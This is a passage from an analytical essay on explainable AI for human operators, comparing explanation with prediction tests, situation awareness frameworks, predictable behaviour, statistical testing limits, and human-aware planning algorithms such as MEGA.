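This last result may partly reflect the payoffs. Even someone who knew the rule would earn an average of only 1 cent for accepting advice on an object that didn't fit it (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so participants had little reason to take the risk. Accuracy is also not enough to judge a system by, because the payoff depends on whether people can recognise where the errors are. If Marvin is right 85% of the time and its errors are random, accepting all its advice earns an average of 1 cent per object, but if the errors make up a group that the participant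 can recognise, accepting advice only on the other objects raises the average to 3.4 cents.

Each condition had only 25 participants, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. Participants also found out immediately whether each decision was right, which many operators never do. Most importantly, participants were given no explanation of Marvin, so the experiment supports the claim that operators need an accurate picture of a system's errors but doesn't show that explanations are the way to provide it. Bansal and colleagues warn that an explanation may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and they suggest explaining the error boundary itself. Research on this question still seems limited, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes little earlier work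 comparing different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update moves the errors

An operator's mental model can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier study, which several of them worked on, where replacing an AI model with a more accurate one could make the human-AI team perform worse. This happened when the new model made mistakes in cases the old one had got right, because people had learned to trust the AI in those cases.

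Suppose the hospital updates its ventilator software. The old version made 130 errors in 1,000 predictions, 100 of them about lung patients. The new version makes 90, so its accuracy rises from 87% to 91%. But 10 of its errors concern lung patients and 80 concern other patients. If the clinicians still check only the predictions about lung patients, and correct every error among them, they will miss 80 errors instead of 30.

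The earlier study measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the old version got 870 cases right and the new one gets 70 of those wrong, compatibility is 800 out of 870, or 92%. Like the surrogate's 95% fidelity, this average sounds good but does not show whether the new errors fall where people have stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers penalise new errors of this kind during training. The hospital could also tell its clinicians where the new version goes wrong, but they would then have to drop a habit that had worked and learn a new one with each update.

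### Whether readable models must be less accurate

Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and illustrated it with a graph. DARPA hoped to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. Cynthia Rudin denies that developers generally have to choose between the two, and Sokol and Flach cite her when they say engineers are wrong to consider them inherently incompatible.

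Zhou and Danks argue that there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy because readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate, and the argument doesn't show how large any gap would be. DARPA's graph doesn't show that either, because it is only notional. A developer can measure the gap for a particular task by training both kinds of model and comparing them, and it may differ between tasks.

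Zhou and Danks object that the argument treats accuracy as the only goal. Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about teams: a slightly less accurate model may be worth having if people can learn when it fails. In their game, a system that was right 80% of the time would earn 3.2 cents per object if its errors were easy to recognise, while the 85% accurate system, whose errors were scattered, would earn 1 cent. But a readable model's errors aren't always easy to recognise. A short rule list may treat very different cases alike and be wrong about some of them for reasons nobody can see from the rules.

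More recent evidence suggests that people can sometimes learn how a system behaves even if they can't read it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a feed that one of the algorithms had ranked, with no information about how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did well even with algorithms based on large language models, if the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When an algorithm did not meet these conditions, they did little better than chance, even if it only counted certain terms.

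A developer may therefore be able to keep an accurate but unreadable model and still give operators a good idea of what it will do. The study did not test whether the predictable algorithms performed their task well, so it doesn't settle the dispute between DARPA and Rudin. It also tested people on everyday posts, and an operator who predicts a system well in everyday cases may still be wrong about the rare hazardous ones.

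## The case for prediction as the test of an explanation

Operators usually have to act before they know how things will turn out. The search robot's supervisor must decide whether to stop it at a damaged staircase before it starts to climb, and a driver must take over from a self-driving car before it hits something. Both need to know what the machine is about to do. If prediction is the test of an explanation, then an explanation fails when they still can't predict this, even if they found it satisfying.

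Anyone can also check a prediction. If a supervisor says the robot will turn left, we can compare her answer with what the robot does, but we have nothing to compare it with if she says that an explanation makes sense. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to rate explanations of a model and to predict its outputs, and found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly.

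Defenders of the other aims need prediction too. Zerilli and Fleisher use it to judge explanations of single outputs, and the warning about lung patients helps the clinician because she learns from it where to expect errors. Supporters of prediction can therefore argue that it is the standard for judging DARPA's other two aims as well as an aim itself.

### Situation awareness

Much of this thinking comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. As cockpits became more automated, researchers began to study how well pilots kept track of what their aircraft were doing, which they call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition, given in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future.

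In the damaged building, the supervisor perceives that the robot has turned away from the short corridor. She comprehends the turn when she realises that debris is in the way and the robot is working properly. She projects when she works out that the detour will leave the robot too little battery to return by the same route. Each level builds on the one before. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, researchers in many fields treat this model as foundational.

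A standard way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a scene, ask the person questions at each level, and compare the answers with the facts. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used this technique to find which levels explanations support. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues used it with replays of drives on public roads, asking people what the car's inputs were, why it was acting as it did, and what it would do if something changed. When the car did something surprising, explanations helped with all three questions, but least with the last. That is a good reason to test projection directly rather than infer it from comprehension.

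### Explanations at three levels

Two frameworks apply Endsley's levels to what a machine should tell its operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes what an autonomous machine's display should show. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) describes what explanations of AI systems in general should contain.

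| Level | Endsley: what the person does | Chen and colleagues: what the display shows | Sanneman and Shah: what the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives the elements of the situation | The machine's current state, goals and proposed actions | What the system did or is doing |
| 2 | Comprehends their meaning | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | Why it did so |
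| 3 | Projects them into the near future | The outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty | What it will do next, or would do if things changed |

Unlike Endsley, Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels. When time is short, they think it may be enough to know the machine's proposed action and its predicted outcome. This helps the case for prediction because they would leave out the reasoning, which is what most people mean by an explanation.

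However, the two frameworks mean different things by level 3. In Chen and colleagues' model, the operator reads the machine's own forecast. If the search robot wrongly rates a burnt floor as safe, its display will predict a successful crossing, and a supervisor who trusts the display won't expect the floor to give way. In Sanneman and Shah's framework, the explanation should help the supervisor work out for herself what the robot will do in various circumstances. If she knows that it treats any level surface as safe, she can predict that it will try to cross the burnt floor, and can stop the robot first.

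Many familiar methods, including LIME charts and saliency maps, reach only level 2. The operator who read "heat: 0.45" on the machine alarm had an answer to "why" but no reliable forecast. A counterfactual explanation reaches level 3, but only for the one change it describes.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, suggest that levels 1 and 2 may matter more than level 3 to users of self-driving cars, who are more concerned with the scene they are passing through. This is plausible for a passenger who has no controls, but much less so for a driver who may have to take over. Atakishiyev and colleagues accept that emergencies may also call for level 3.

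### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers test prediction in two main ways. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

For the warehouse vehicle, a forward question could be whether it will slow down on a dry floor with a three-tonne load. For a counterfactual question, the operator could be told that the vehicle stopped with a person two metres away, and asked whether it would still have stopped if the person had been four metres away. Operators need to answer forward questions while working with the vehicle, and counterfactual questions when they are considering a change, such as a different load or route.

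Hase and Bansal adapted both tests, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In the original counterfactual test, people edited an input to make the output change. Hase and Bansal prepared the edits in advance, which makes the test easier to run at scale. In the original forward test, people saw an explanation of the same input they were asked about. That gives the answer away if the explanation includes the output, as a LIME chart often does, so Hase and Bansal explained some inputs and tested people on others.

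An explanation can be accurate and still not help answer a counterfactual question. In one of their examples, a model that sorted film reviews rated this one positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." One method explained the rating with a rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" would very probably get the same result. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model rated it negative. Because the rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", even a reader who understood it perfectly could only guess how the model would rate the altered review.

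### Why the baseline matters

The usual measure of how much an explanation helps is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

People can often predict a good deal of a model's behaviour without an explanation, from common sense or from having watched the model. Hase and Bansal's participants were right more than 60% of the time before they saw any explanations. Without such a baseline, a score of 70% with an explanation could mean that the explanation helped a lot, made no difference or made predictions worse.

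To measure forward simulation, Hase and Bansal showed people 16 examples of the model's outputs without explanations, then asked them to predict its outputs for new inputs. People then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but in the forward test people had also studied the examples twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

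A separate control group avoids this problem, as long as its members have about as much to take in as the group that gets the real explanations. Kenny and colleagues gave their control group placeholder explanations that described only how the car was moving.

### High scores without understanding

Even with a baseline, people can do well on either test without learning how the model behaves. Suppose doctors who know nothing about the ventilator software have to predict whether it will call each patient ready, so they give what they think is the right answer. If they are correct for 70% of patients, the software is correct for 87%, and their mistakes are independent of the software's, they will match its output about 65% of the time (0.70 × 0.87 + 0.30 × 0.13).

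Now the doctors get explanations that highlight useful facts in each patient's record. These raise the doctors' accuracy to 90%, so their answers match the software's about 80% of the time. The test shows a gain of 15 points, but the doctors have learned about the patients, not the software. When the software makes a mistake, they will predict it only if they make the same mistake themselves.

In counterfactual simulation, people can score well by always answering "no change" if most alterations don't affect the output. Suppose 90% of the alterations to patients' records leave the software's output as it was. Without explanations, doctors answer "no change" at random 60% of the time and are right about 58% of the alterations. Confidently written explanations then lead them to think the software's decisions are firm, so they answer "no change" every time and are right about 90%, although they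 don't know which alterations matter.

| Test | Cases | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | As they occur: software right on 87% | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Forward | Balanced: software right on half | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Counterfactual | As they occur: output unchanged in 90% | 58% | 90% | 32 points |
| Counterfactual | Balanced: output unchanged in half | 50% | 50% | 0 |

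The balanced rows show Hase and Bansal's remedy. They chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time for each possible output, and alterations so that the output had an even chance of changing. They also made people answer every question, because otherwise someone with a very narrow rule could look like an expert by answering only the few questions it covered.

Balancing makes the test less like the job, because no hospital would use software that was wrong about half its patients. A score on a balanced test therefore doesn't show how often a clinician will be right on the ward. A hospital would need to run both kinds of test to learn whether an explanation conveys anything about the software and how much it helps in practice.

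### Whether prediction is enough

Speith and colleagues list six abilities that can make up understanding: recognising what an output means, assessing it, predicting it, intervening to change it, explaining it, and designing such a system. If they are right, a test of prediction covers only one of the six.

The prediction test leaves out some of what matters when an operator has to justify acting on an output. In one of Speith and colleagues' examples, a careers consultant can foresee that a hiring system will rank a client highly, but that doesn't show that the client deserves the ranking. A supporter of prediction can reply that the test is only a minimum. An operator has to be able to foresee what the machine will do in order to supervise it, but she also needs her own standards for judging its outputs.

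This reply works only if prediction covers outcomes as well as outputs. The clinician may know that the software will output "ready" without knowing whether the patient will breathe unaided. Chen and colleagues include outcomes in their third level, but simulation tests measure only whether people can predict the output. Spotting a bad output also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Chen and colleagues list the case where an operator rightly overrules a machine but then makes the wrong correction.

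A philosophical objection is that predicting something is different from explaining it. A table listing the alarm's output for every possible input would let an operator predict the output perfectly without explaining it.

In practice nobody could use such a table. With ten signals and ten possible readings for each, it would need ten billion rows. People who do well on inputs they have never seen must have learned something more general than a list. On one view in the philosophy of science, to explain something is to give a generalisation about what would happen if things were different, and broader generalisations explain more. The table is then a very shallow explanation, since each row covers a single case.

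The objection is harder to answer when people predict correctly for the wrong reason. In Kenny and colleagues' tests on a private track, the self-driving car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so anyone watching would have learned to predict this. But the explanation display gave a probability of less than 1% that the car was close to a cyclist, and the safety driver gradually became more cautious, switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planning software received no information about cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

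Someone who believed that the planner had seen the cyclist would have got full marks on a forward test made up of similar approaches. A counterfactual question about what the car would do without its emergency system would have exposed the mistake. Supporters of prediction can therefore fairly reply that the questions were badly chosen. But somebody has to think of the right question first, and in this case the explanation raised the suspicion.

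Explanations can also serve purposes other than immediate prediction. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, take the view that what counts as an explanation depends on what its user needs, already knows and wants to achieve. One such purpose is learning. The National Academies committee thinks that people under time pressure will decide mainly from what the display shows them at that moment, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for later. But a better mental model ought to lead to better predictions eventually. Learning is therefore an objection to testing people's predictions too soon, and testing them again on new cases after days or weeks of work would meet it.

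Accountability is a more serious exception, though it involves some prediction. In Speith and colleagues' hiring example, an auditor who certifies the system as fair has to predict that its outputs will stay fair. But a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the system treated her unfairly needs to assess a decision it has already made. Operators are in a similar position when they have to account for a decision they based on an output. The parole officer in the reoffending example could pass a simulation test by using race to predict the system's outputs and still give a court a false reason. When operators must answer for their decisions, a prediction test has to be combined with a check that the explanation is faithful.

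## The case for predictable behaviour over explanation

Explaining a machine is only one way to help its operator predict what it will do. Developers can also make the machine behave consistently, its owners can limit the conditions it works in, and the operator can practise with it. Supporters of these other methods think that they should come before explanation, and that an operator with a predictable machine can often do without it.

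Explanations take time to read, which operators may not have. Suppose one person supervises 20 warehouse vehicles, and each makes an unusual decision every ten minutes. If it takes 20 seconds to read and check an explanation, the supervisor will spend 40 seconds of every minute on explanations. If the vehicles always stop for people and always wait when something blocks their lane, the supervisor can safely ignore most of these decisions. Predictable behaviour also helps people nearby, such as a worker who crosses in front of a vehicle. She needs to know beforehand that it will stop, and an explanation of why it didn't would come too late to help her.

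### Wood on military AI

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as important for military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that people overstate its value there. In his view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair these systems, and matter far less to the people who use them in the field.

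The argument starts with autonomous weapons that armies have had for decades, most of which contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on the radio signals that radar stations give off. The soldier who launches it has to know when it will work and when it won't. Understanding why it works or fails might help soldiers learn its limits faster, but they can learn those limits in training without an engineer's knowledge of the missile.

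Wood accepts that more advanced AI will sometimes surprise people, because no training can cover every situation. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will find. Wood replies that this is equally true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a fully deterministic program. He cares whether the operator can predict what the drone will do if it meets a given obstacle, such as a flooded passage.

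Explanations can't help during an unsupervised mission, because nobody is there to read them. Explaining a drone's decisions beforehand would mean covering every object it might meet, from every angle and in every light, so the explanation would be either too long to use or incomplete.

An explanation might help when someone can step in, but Wood sees several dangers. The explanation may be misleading. He cites Cynthia Rudin's example of an image classifier whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". A short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. Commanders may also start to believe that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, and cut back on training.

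Wood's main historical case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people on board. He blames a poor interface, bad communication between units and overconfidence in the ship's combat system, and argues that an explainable system would not have fixed these. The case shows that technical transparency isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence against explanations for operators, since a better interface might well have shown the crew what the identification was based on.

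### Handlers and dogs

Wood compares an opaque AI system to a dog that works with soldiers. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who knows it well can usually tell what it is about to do. Wood recognises six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. One means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and has to go on the leash at once. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know what Buddy's normal sniffing looks like. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general much better than Wood does and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

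Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the comparison into a proposal for high-stakes work such as medicine and war. People who work with opaque systems should see themselves as handlers rather than users, and should be involved at every stage:

- While developers are training the system, its future handler learns what data they use, sees what mistakes it makes and tries to trick it into more.
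- In the field, the handler judges whether conditions suit the system, refuses to use it if they don't, and bears responsibility for what it does.
- Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find the cause of any failure and learns what they have changed.

Wood concedes that explanations may help a handler who already knows the system well to predict it better. They could also create a false sense of security and weaken the handler's intuitions, and he thinks only research on real teams can show which effect is stronger. He also concedes, perhaps with more damage to his case, that the trust that comes from familiarity doesn't necessarily bring better predictions, and that people need some technical knowledge as well. A handler whose trust grows faster than their ability to predict the system is worse off than someone who is unfamiliar with it and wary.

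The comparison with dogs also has limits, several of which Wood points out. Machines that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas a dog's mistake is its own. Dogs go wrong out of fear or frenzy, which people can recognise, while AI systems go wrong because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference. Soldiers can also grow too fond of their machines, and Wood mentions one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

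Because the errors are so different from human ones, intuition may be a poor guide to them. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a language model that was told a surgeon is a boy's father and then asked who the surgeon is to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the usual answer to a similar, well-known riddle. The mistake looks absurd to anyone who judges the model as they would a person, but not to someone who knows that it reproduces likely patterns from its training data.

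Stadelmann and colleagues therefore want everyone who works with such systems to understand the basics of machine learning. In one of their hypothetical cases, software marks a site as hostile because it resembles sites from earlier conflicts, although the site has since become a civilian supply depot. An operator who understands where the software's confidence comes from will know to check what has changed since its training. Stadelmann and colleagues also propose special training centres where people and AI systems practise together, which is close to what Wood recommends. Teaching operators how the system works takes no time during an operation, so the shortage of time is an argument only against explaining each output.

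### Making behaviour easier to foresee

The most direct method is to restrict the machine to conditions in which it behaves well. A warehouse might allow its vehicles to drive only on dry floors, in marked lanes and with loads under two tonnes. Limits like these work best if the operator or a simple sensor can check them. A learned model often can't check them itself because, as Stadelmann and colleagues point out, it will produce an answer even for an input far from its training data.

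The developers then test the machine within those limits, and operators practise with it, including at the edges of its range and when it fails. Developers can go further and program a machine to choose the action its operator expects, even when another action would be better.

Designers of human-machine teams often require a machine to be observable, predictable and directable. People must be able to see its status and what it is about to do, predict its behaviour well enough to plan their own actions around it, and change what it does. For example, a warehouse vehicle might signal before it turns, always give way at crossings and stop when the supervisor presses a button. The signal shows people what the vehicle is about to do without giving a reason, and the button limits the harm when they have predicted wrongly.

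The drawback of restriction is that the machine does less. If the hospital used its ventilator software only for the 850 patients without chronic lung disease, the error rate would fall from 13% to about 3.5%. But clinicians would have to assess the other 150 patients without it, including 50 for whom it would have been right. Wood expects responsible forces to program weapons cautiously in war, so that the weapons hit fewer wrong targets but also miss more real ones. The loss in performance depends on how often cases fall outside the limits and how well people handle those cases.

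### What 3,000 successful trials show

Suppose a warehouse vehicle completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A vehicle that fails on 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 3,000, and a vehicle with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If a vehicle does pass all 3,000, statisticians therefore put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs gives this figure quickly.

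A bound of 0.1% may not be good enough. A vehicle with that failure rate would fail about once a day if it met 1,000 such situations daily. Small error rates also add up within a single job. Stadelmann and colleagues describe inspection software that gets 95% of images right but has to check up to 30 images of each item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 images is 78.5%.

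Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets a very low failure rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets this target, engineers would need about three billion test hours without such an error, or over 340,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft. They therefore also have to rely on knowledge of how the aircraft works, so someone must understand the machine even if its operator needs no explanation.

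The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers ran a deterministic vehicle through 100 situations 30 times each, they would learn nothing new from the repeats. They would have only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be about 3%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. If 4% of the 3,000 runs involved a hazard, as in the earlier warehouse example, but none took place on a wet floor, the bound would not cover behaviour on wet floors.

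| Situations | Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All, in the tested mix | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Hazardous | 120 | 2.5% |
| Wet floor | 0 | None |

The vehicle could still fail in one hazardous situation out of 40, and the test gives no information about wet floors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Which agent is chosen for deployment can depend on the sample of tasks in the evaluation and their mix of difficulties.

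### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

More testing under the same conditions may not help when the conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment after seeing only its actions and their results in the original one. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal representation of what causes what, which the observer can't see, and that it takes the action with the best results according to that model. They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the original environment.

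After the environment shifts, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, because every world model that fits the evidence ranks some other action above it. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one. If an agent has five options, weak predictability may leave four open, but that could be enough if the excluded action is the dangerous one.

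Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call a tablet and an injection. In the original group of patients, 40% have healthy blood pressure. Among these patients, the tablet always works and the injection works half the time. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. An observer can't be sure that the AI will choose the tablet for these patients, because both of the world models below fit everything the observer has seen.

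| World model | Predicted success of tablet | Predicted success of injection | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 20% | Tablet |
| Model 2 | 40% | 80% | Injection |

The observer has never seen how the treatments work in the other 60% of patients once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Among the 40% with naturally healthy blood pressure, the tablet does better by 50 percentage points, which contributes 20 points to its lead across the whole group. But for the other 60%, the AI's model could predict anything from the tablet always working and the injection never working to the reverse. The tablet's overall lead in the AI's model could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. Because the lead could be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment, and the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

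Watching more patients of the same kind would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the observer knows all the success rates exactly. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much behaviour they have seen.

This result seriously weakens the hope that familiarity with a system can replace knowledge of its internals. A handler also learns by watching behaviour, so the same limit applies. An observer who knew that the AI used Model 1 could predict that it would choose the tablet. Bellot and colleagues hope that their results will support the case for designing AI systems with suitable world models and finding out what those models contain. Most explanations for operators don't show what a system's world model contains. A heatmap for one patient, for example, wouldn't show what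 the AI's model predicts about the second drug.

However, the theorem covers every world model that fits the evidence, even far-fetched ones, and does not account for how likely each one is. A doctor might dismiss Model 2 as medically implausible and predict the tablet with some confidence, but she would be relying on the AI to share her medical common sense, which the surgeon riddle shows can be risky.

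### Keeping the shift small

Supporters of restriction can reply that nobody has to use a system in conditions so different from those it was tested in, and the mathematics supports them. Suppose 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and the treatments worked as before in that group. These patients would give the tablet a 45-point lead, which the remaining 10% could raise or lower by at most 10 points. The AI's model would have to favour the tablet by at least 35 points, so the observer could rule out the injection. In this example, the observer can rule it out whenever more than two thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure.

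Testing in more varied conditions also helps. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can make tighter predictions about an agent that is competent in several environments. The hospital could also try the AI under close supervision on a small group of patients who take the second drug before using it for everyone.

This reply depends on somebody noticing that conditions have changed. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of software that flags sudden departures from normal movement patterns but misses a slow drift that would worry an experienced analyst. A list of permitted conditions has a similar weakness, because it covers only the variables its writers thought of. It works best where the owner controls the surroundings, as in a warehouse. The reply is weakest in war, the field Wood writes about, because the enemy has a strong reason to create untested conditions. Wood expects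 handlers to hold a system back in unfamiliar surroundings, but they may not realise in time that the surroundings are unfamiliar.

### Predicting performance task by task

Limits are harder to set for general-purpose systems such as language models, because people give them many different tasks. As with the ventilator software, an average score doesn't show whether a particular answer will be right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* about the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition.

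Some researchers train an assessor, a separate model that estimates how likely an AI system is to succeed at a given task. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes training the assessor on test results from various systems and tasks. An operator could then give the system a task with an estimated 95% chance of success and withhold one with a 40% chance.

Zhou and colleagues base their assessors on 18 scales that measure what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers then worked out the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. In a simplified version with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the system is only at level 2.

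Assessors that used these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that worked directly from the text, especially for new kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such predictions to mark out the areas in which a system is safe to use, which would be a more detailed version of the warehouse's list of permitted conditions. This approach would also combine prediction with explanation by giving the operator a reason for each forecast. But it predicts only whether the system will succeed, not what it will do if it fails. An operator who lets an agent manage a database needs to know whether a failure means a wrong date or a deleted table.

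In their study of such agents, Rabanser and colleagues ask whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator decide which tasks to check. They would help only if its confidence were higher on the tasks it completes than on those it fails.

They also measure consistency by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Constant failure gets the top score because an operator can plan around a task that an agent never completes.

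Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its range, while a very capable one can be unreliable.

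## Acting as expected or explaining a surprise

Human-aware planning, a branch of robotics research, lets a robot weigh acting as its operator expects against explaining a surprise, and it expresses this trade-off in exact mathematical terms. A planner is software that works out a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A human-aware planner also takes into account what the person watching believes.

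### Two models of the same robot

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a planner that uses two models. The robot plans with its own model, Mᴿ, which contains facts about its surroundings, its goal, and the actions it can take, including each action's requirements, effects and cost. The observer's model, Mᴿₕ, is the robot's estimate of what the observer believes about the same things.

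The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, and the optimal plan is the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal. If the robot's model and the observer's model have different optimal plans, the robot's best plan will look like a mistake to the observer.

The robot can respond by choosing an explicable plan, meaning the one closest to the observer's expectations among those that work in its own model. It can also change the observer's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of changes to the observer's model that makes the robot's plan optimal there. The paper contrasts this with a "soliloquy", in which a machine justifies its plan purely in terms of its own model. In model reconciliation, the robot supplies the facts the observer lacks so that she can see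 for herself that the plan is good. The researchers assume that she plans as well as the robot does.

### How the MEGA search works

Suppose the search robot's supervisor doesn't know about the debris in the short corridor, or that a wall on the longer route has collapsed, leaving a gap the robot can drive through. She thinks taking the corridor requires 12 units of effort, but it requires 20 because the robot has to clear the debris. The detour through the gap requires 16.

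If she hears only about the debris, she will expect the robot to clear it, since she thinks there is no other way through. If she hears only about the gap, she will still expect the robot to take the corridor, which she thinks is the easier route. The detour makes sense to her only if she knows both facts.

Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm, MEGA, chooses a plan π and an explanation E together. It minimises

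|E| + α × [C(π, Mᴿ) − C*]

where |E| is the number of facts told and C* is the cost of the robot's own best plan. The designer sets α, which determines how many facts the robot will tell to save a unit of effort. The plan must work in the robot's model, and it must be optimal in the observer's model once she has heard the explanation. The search runs as follows.

1. Start with the observer's model as it is and an empty explanation.
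2. Find the optimal plan in that model, work out what it would cost in the robot's model, and score it with the formula.
3. If the plan is also optimal in the robot's model, stop and return the best-scoring plan and explanation found so far.
4. Otherwise, make new versions of the observer's model, each with one more correction that either removes a false belief or adds a missing fact.
5. Go back to step 2 with the version that has the fewest corrections.

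The search can safely stop at step 3 because every remaining version needs at least as many corrections, and no plan can have an extra cost below zero.

In the damaged building, the search covers four versions of the supervisor's model. To keep the example simple, "take the corridor" counts as one action, so she isn't surprised if the robot clears debris on the way.

| What the robot tells her | Route she then expects | Cost to the robot | Score |
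|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor | 20 | 4α |
| Debris in the corridor | Corridor | 20 | 1 + 4α |
| Gap in the wall | Corridor | 20 | 1 + 4α |
| Both facts | Detour | 16 | 2 |

If α is below 0.5, the robot clears the corridor and says nothing. If α is above 0.5, it takes the detour and explains both facts. The designer can change α without repeating the search, because only the scores change.

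Sometimes the robot can't do what the observer expects, so even its most explicable plan needs a short explanation. In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, rubble that the robot can't move blocks the path its commander expects it to take. The robot can clear a different passage and tell the commander one fact, that the expected path is blocked. Or it can take its own best route, which requires telling the commander three facts.

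The search is slow because each version of the observer's model is a new planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tested a quicker version that checks only one optimal plan per model and can miss the best compromise. On three bartending problems with ten differences between the models, it still took between 16 and 93 minutes. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) instead treats each message as an action and translates everything into a single ordinary planning problem. This method solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for the quick version of MEGA, but an operator still couldn't rely on it in an emergency.

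### Letting some surprise remain

MEGA requires the plan to make complete sense to the observer. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, drop this requirement and minimise the sum of three costs:

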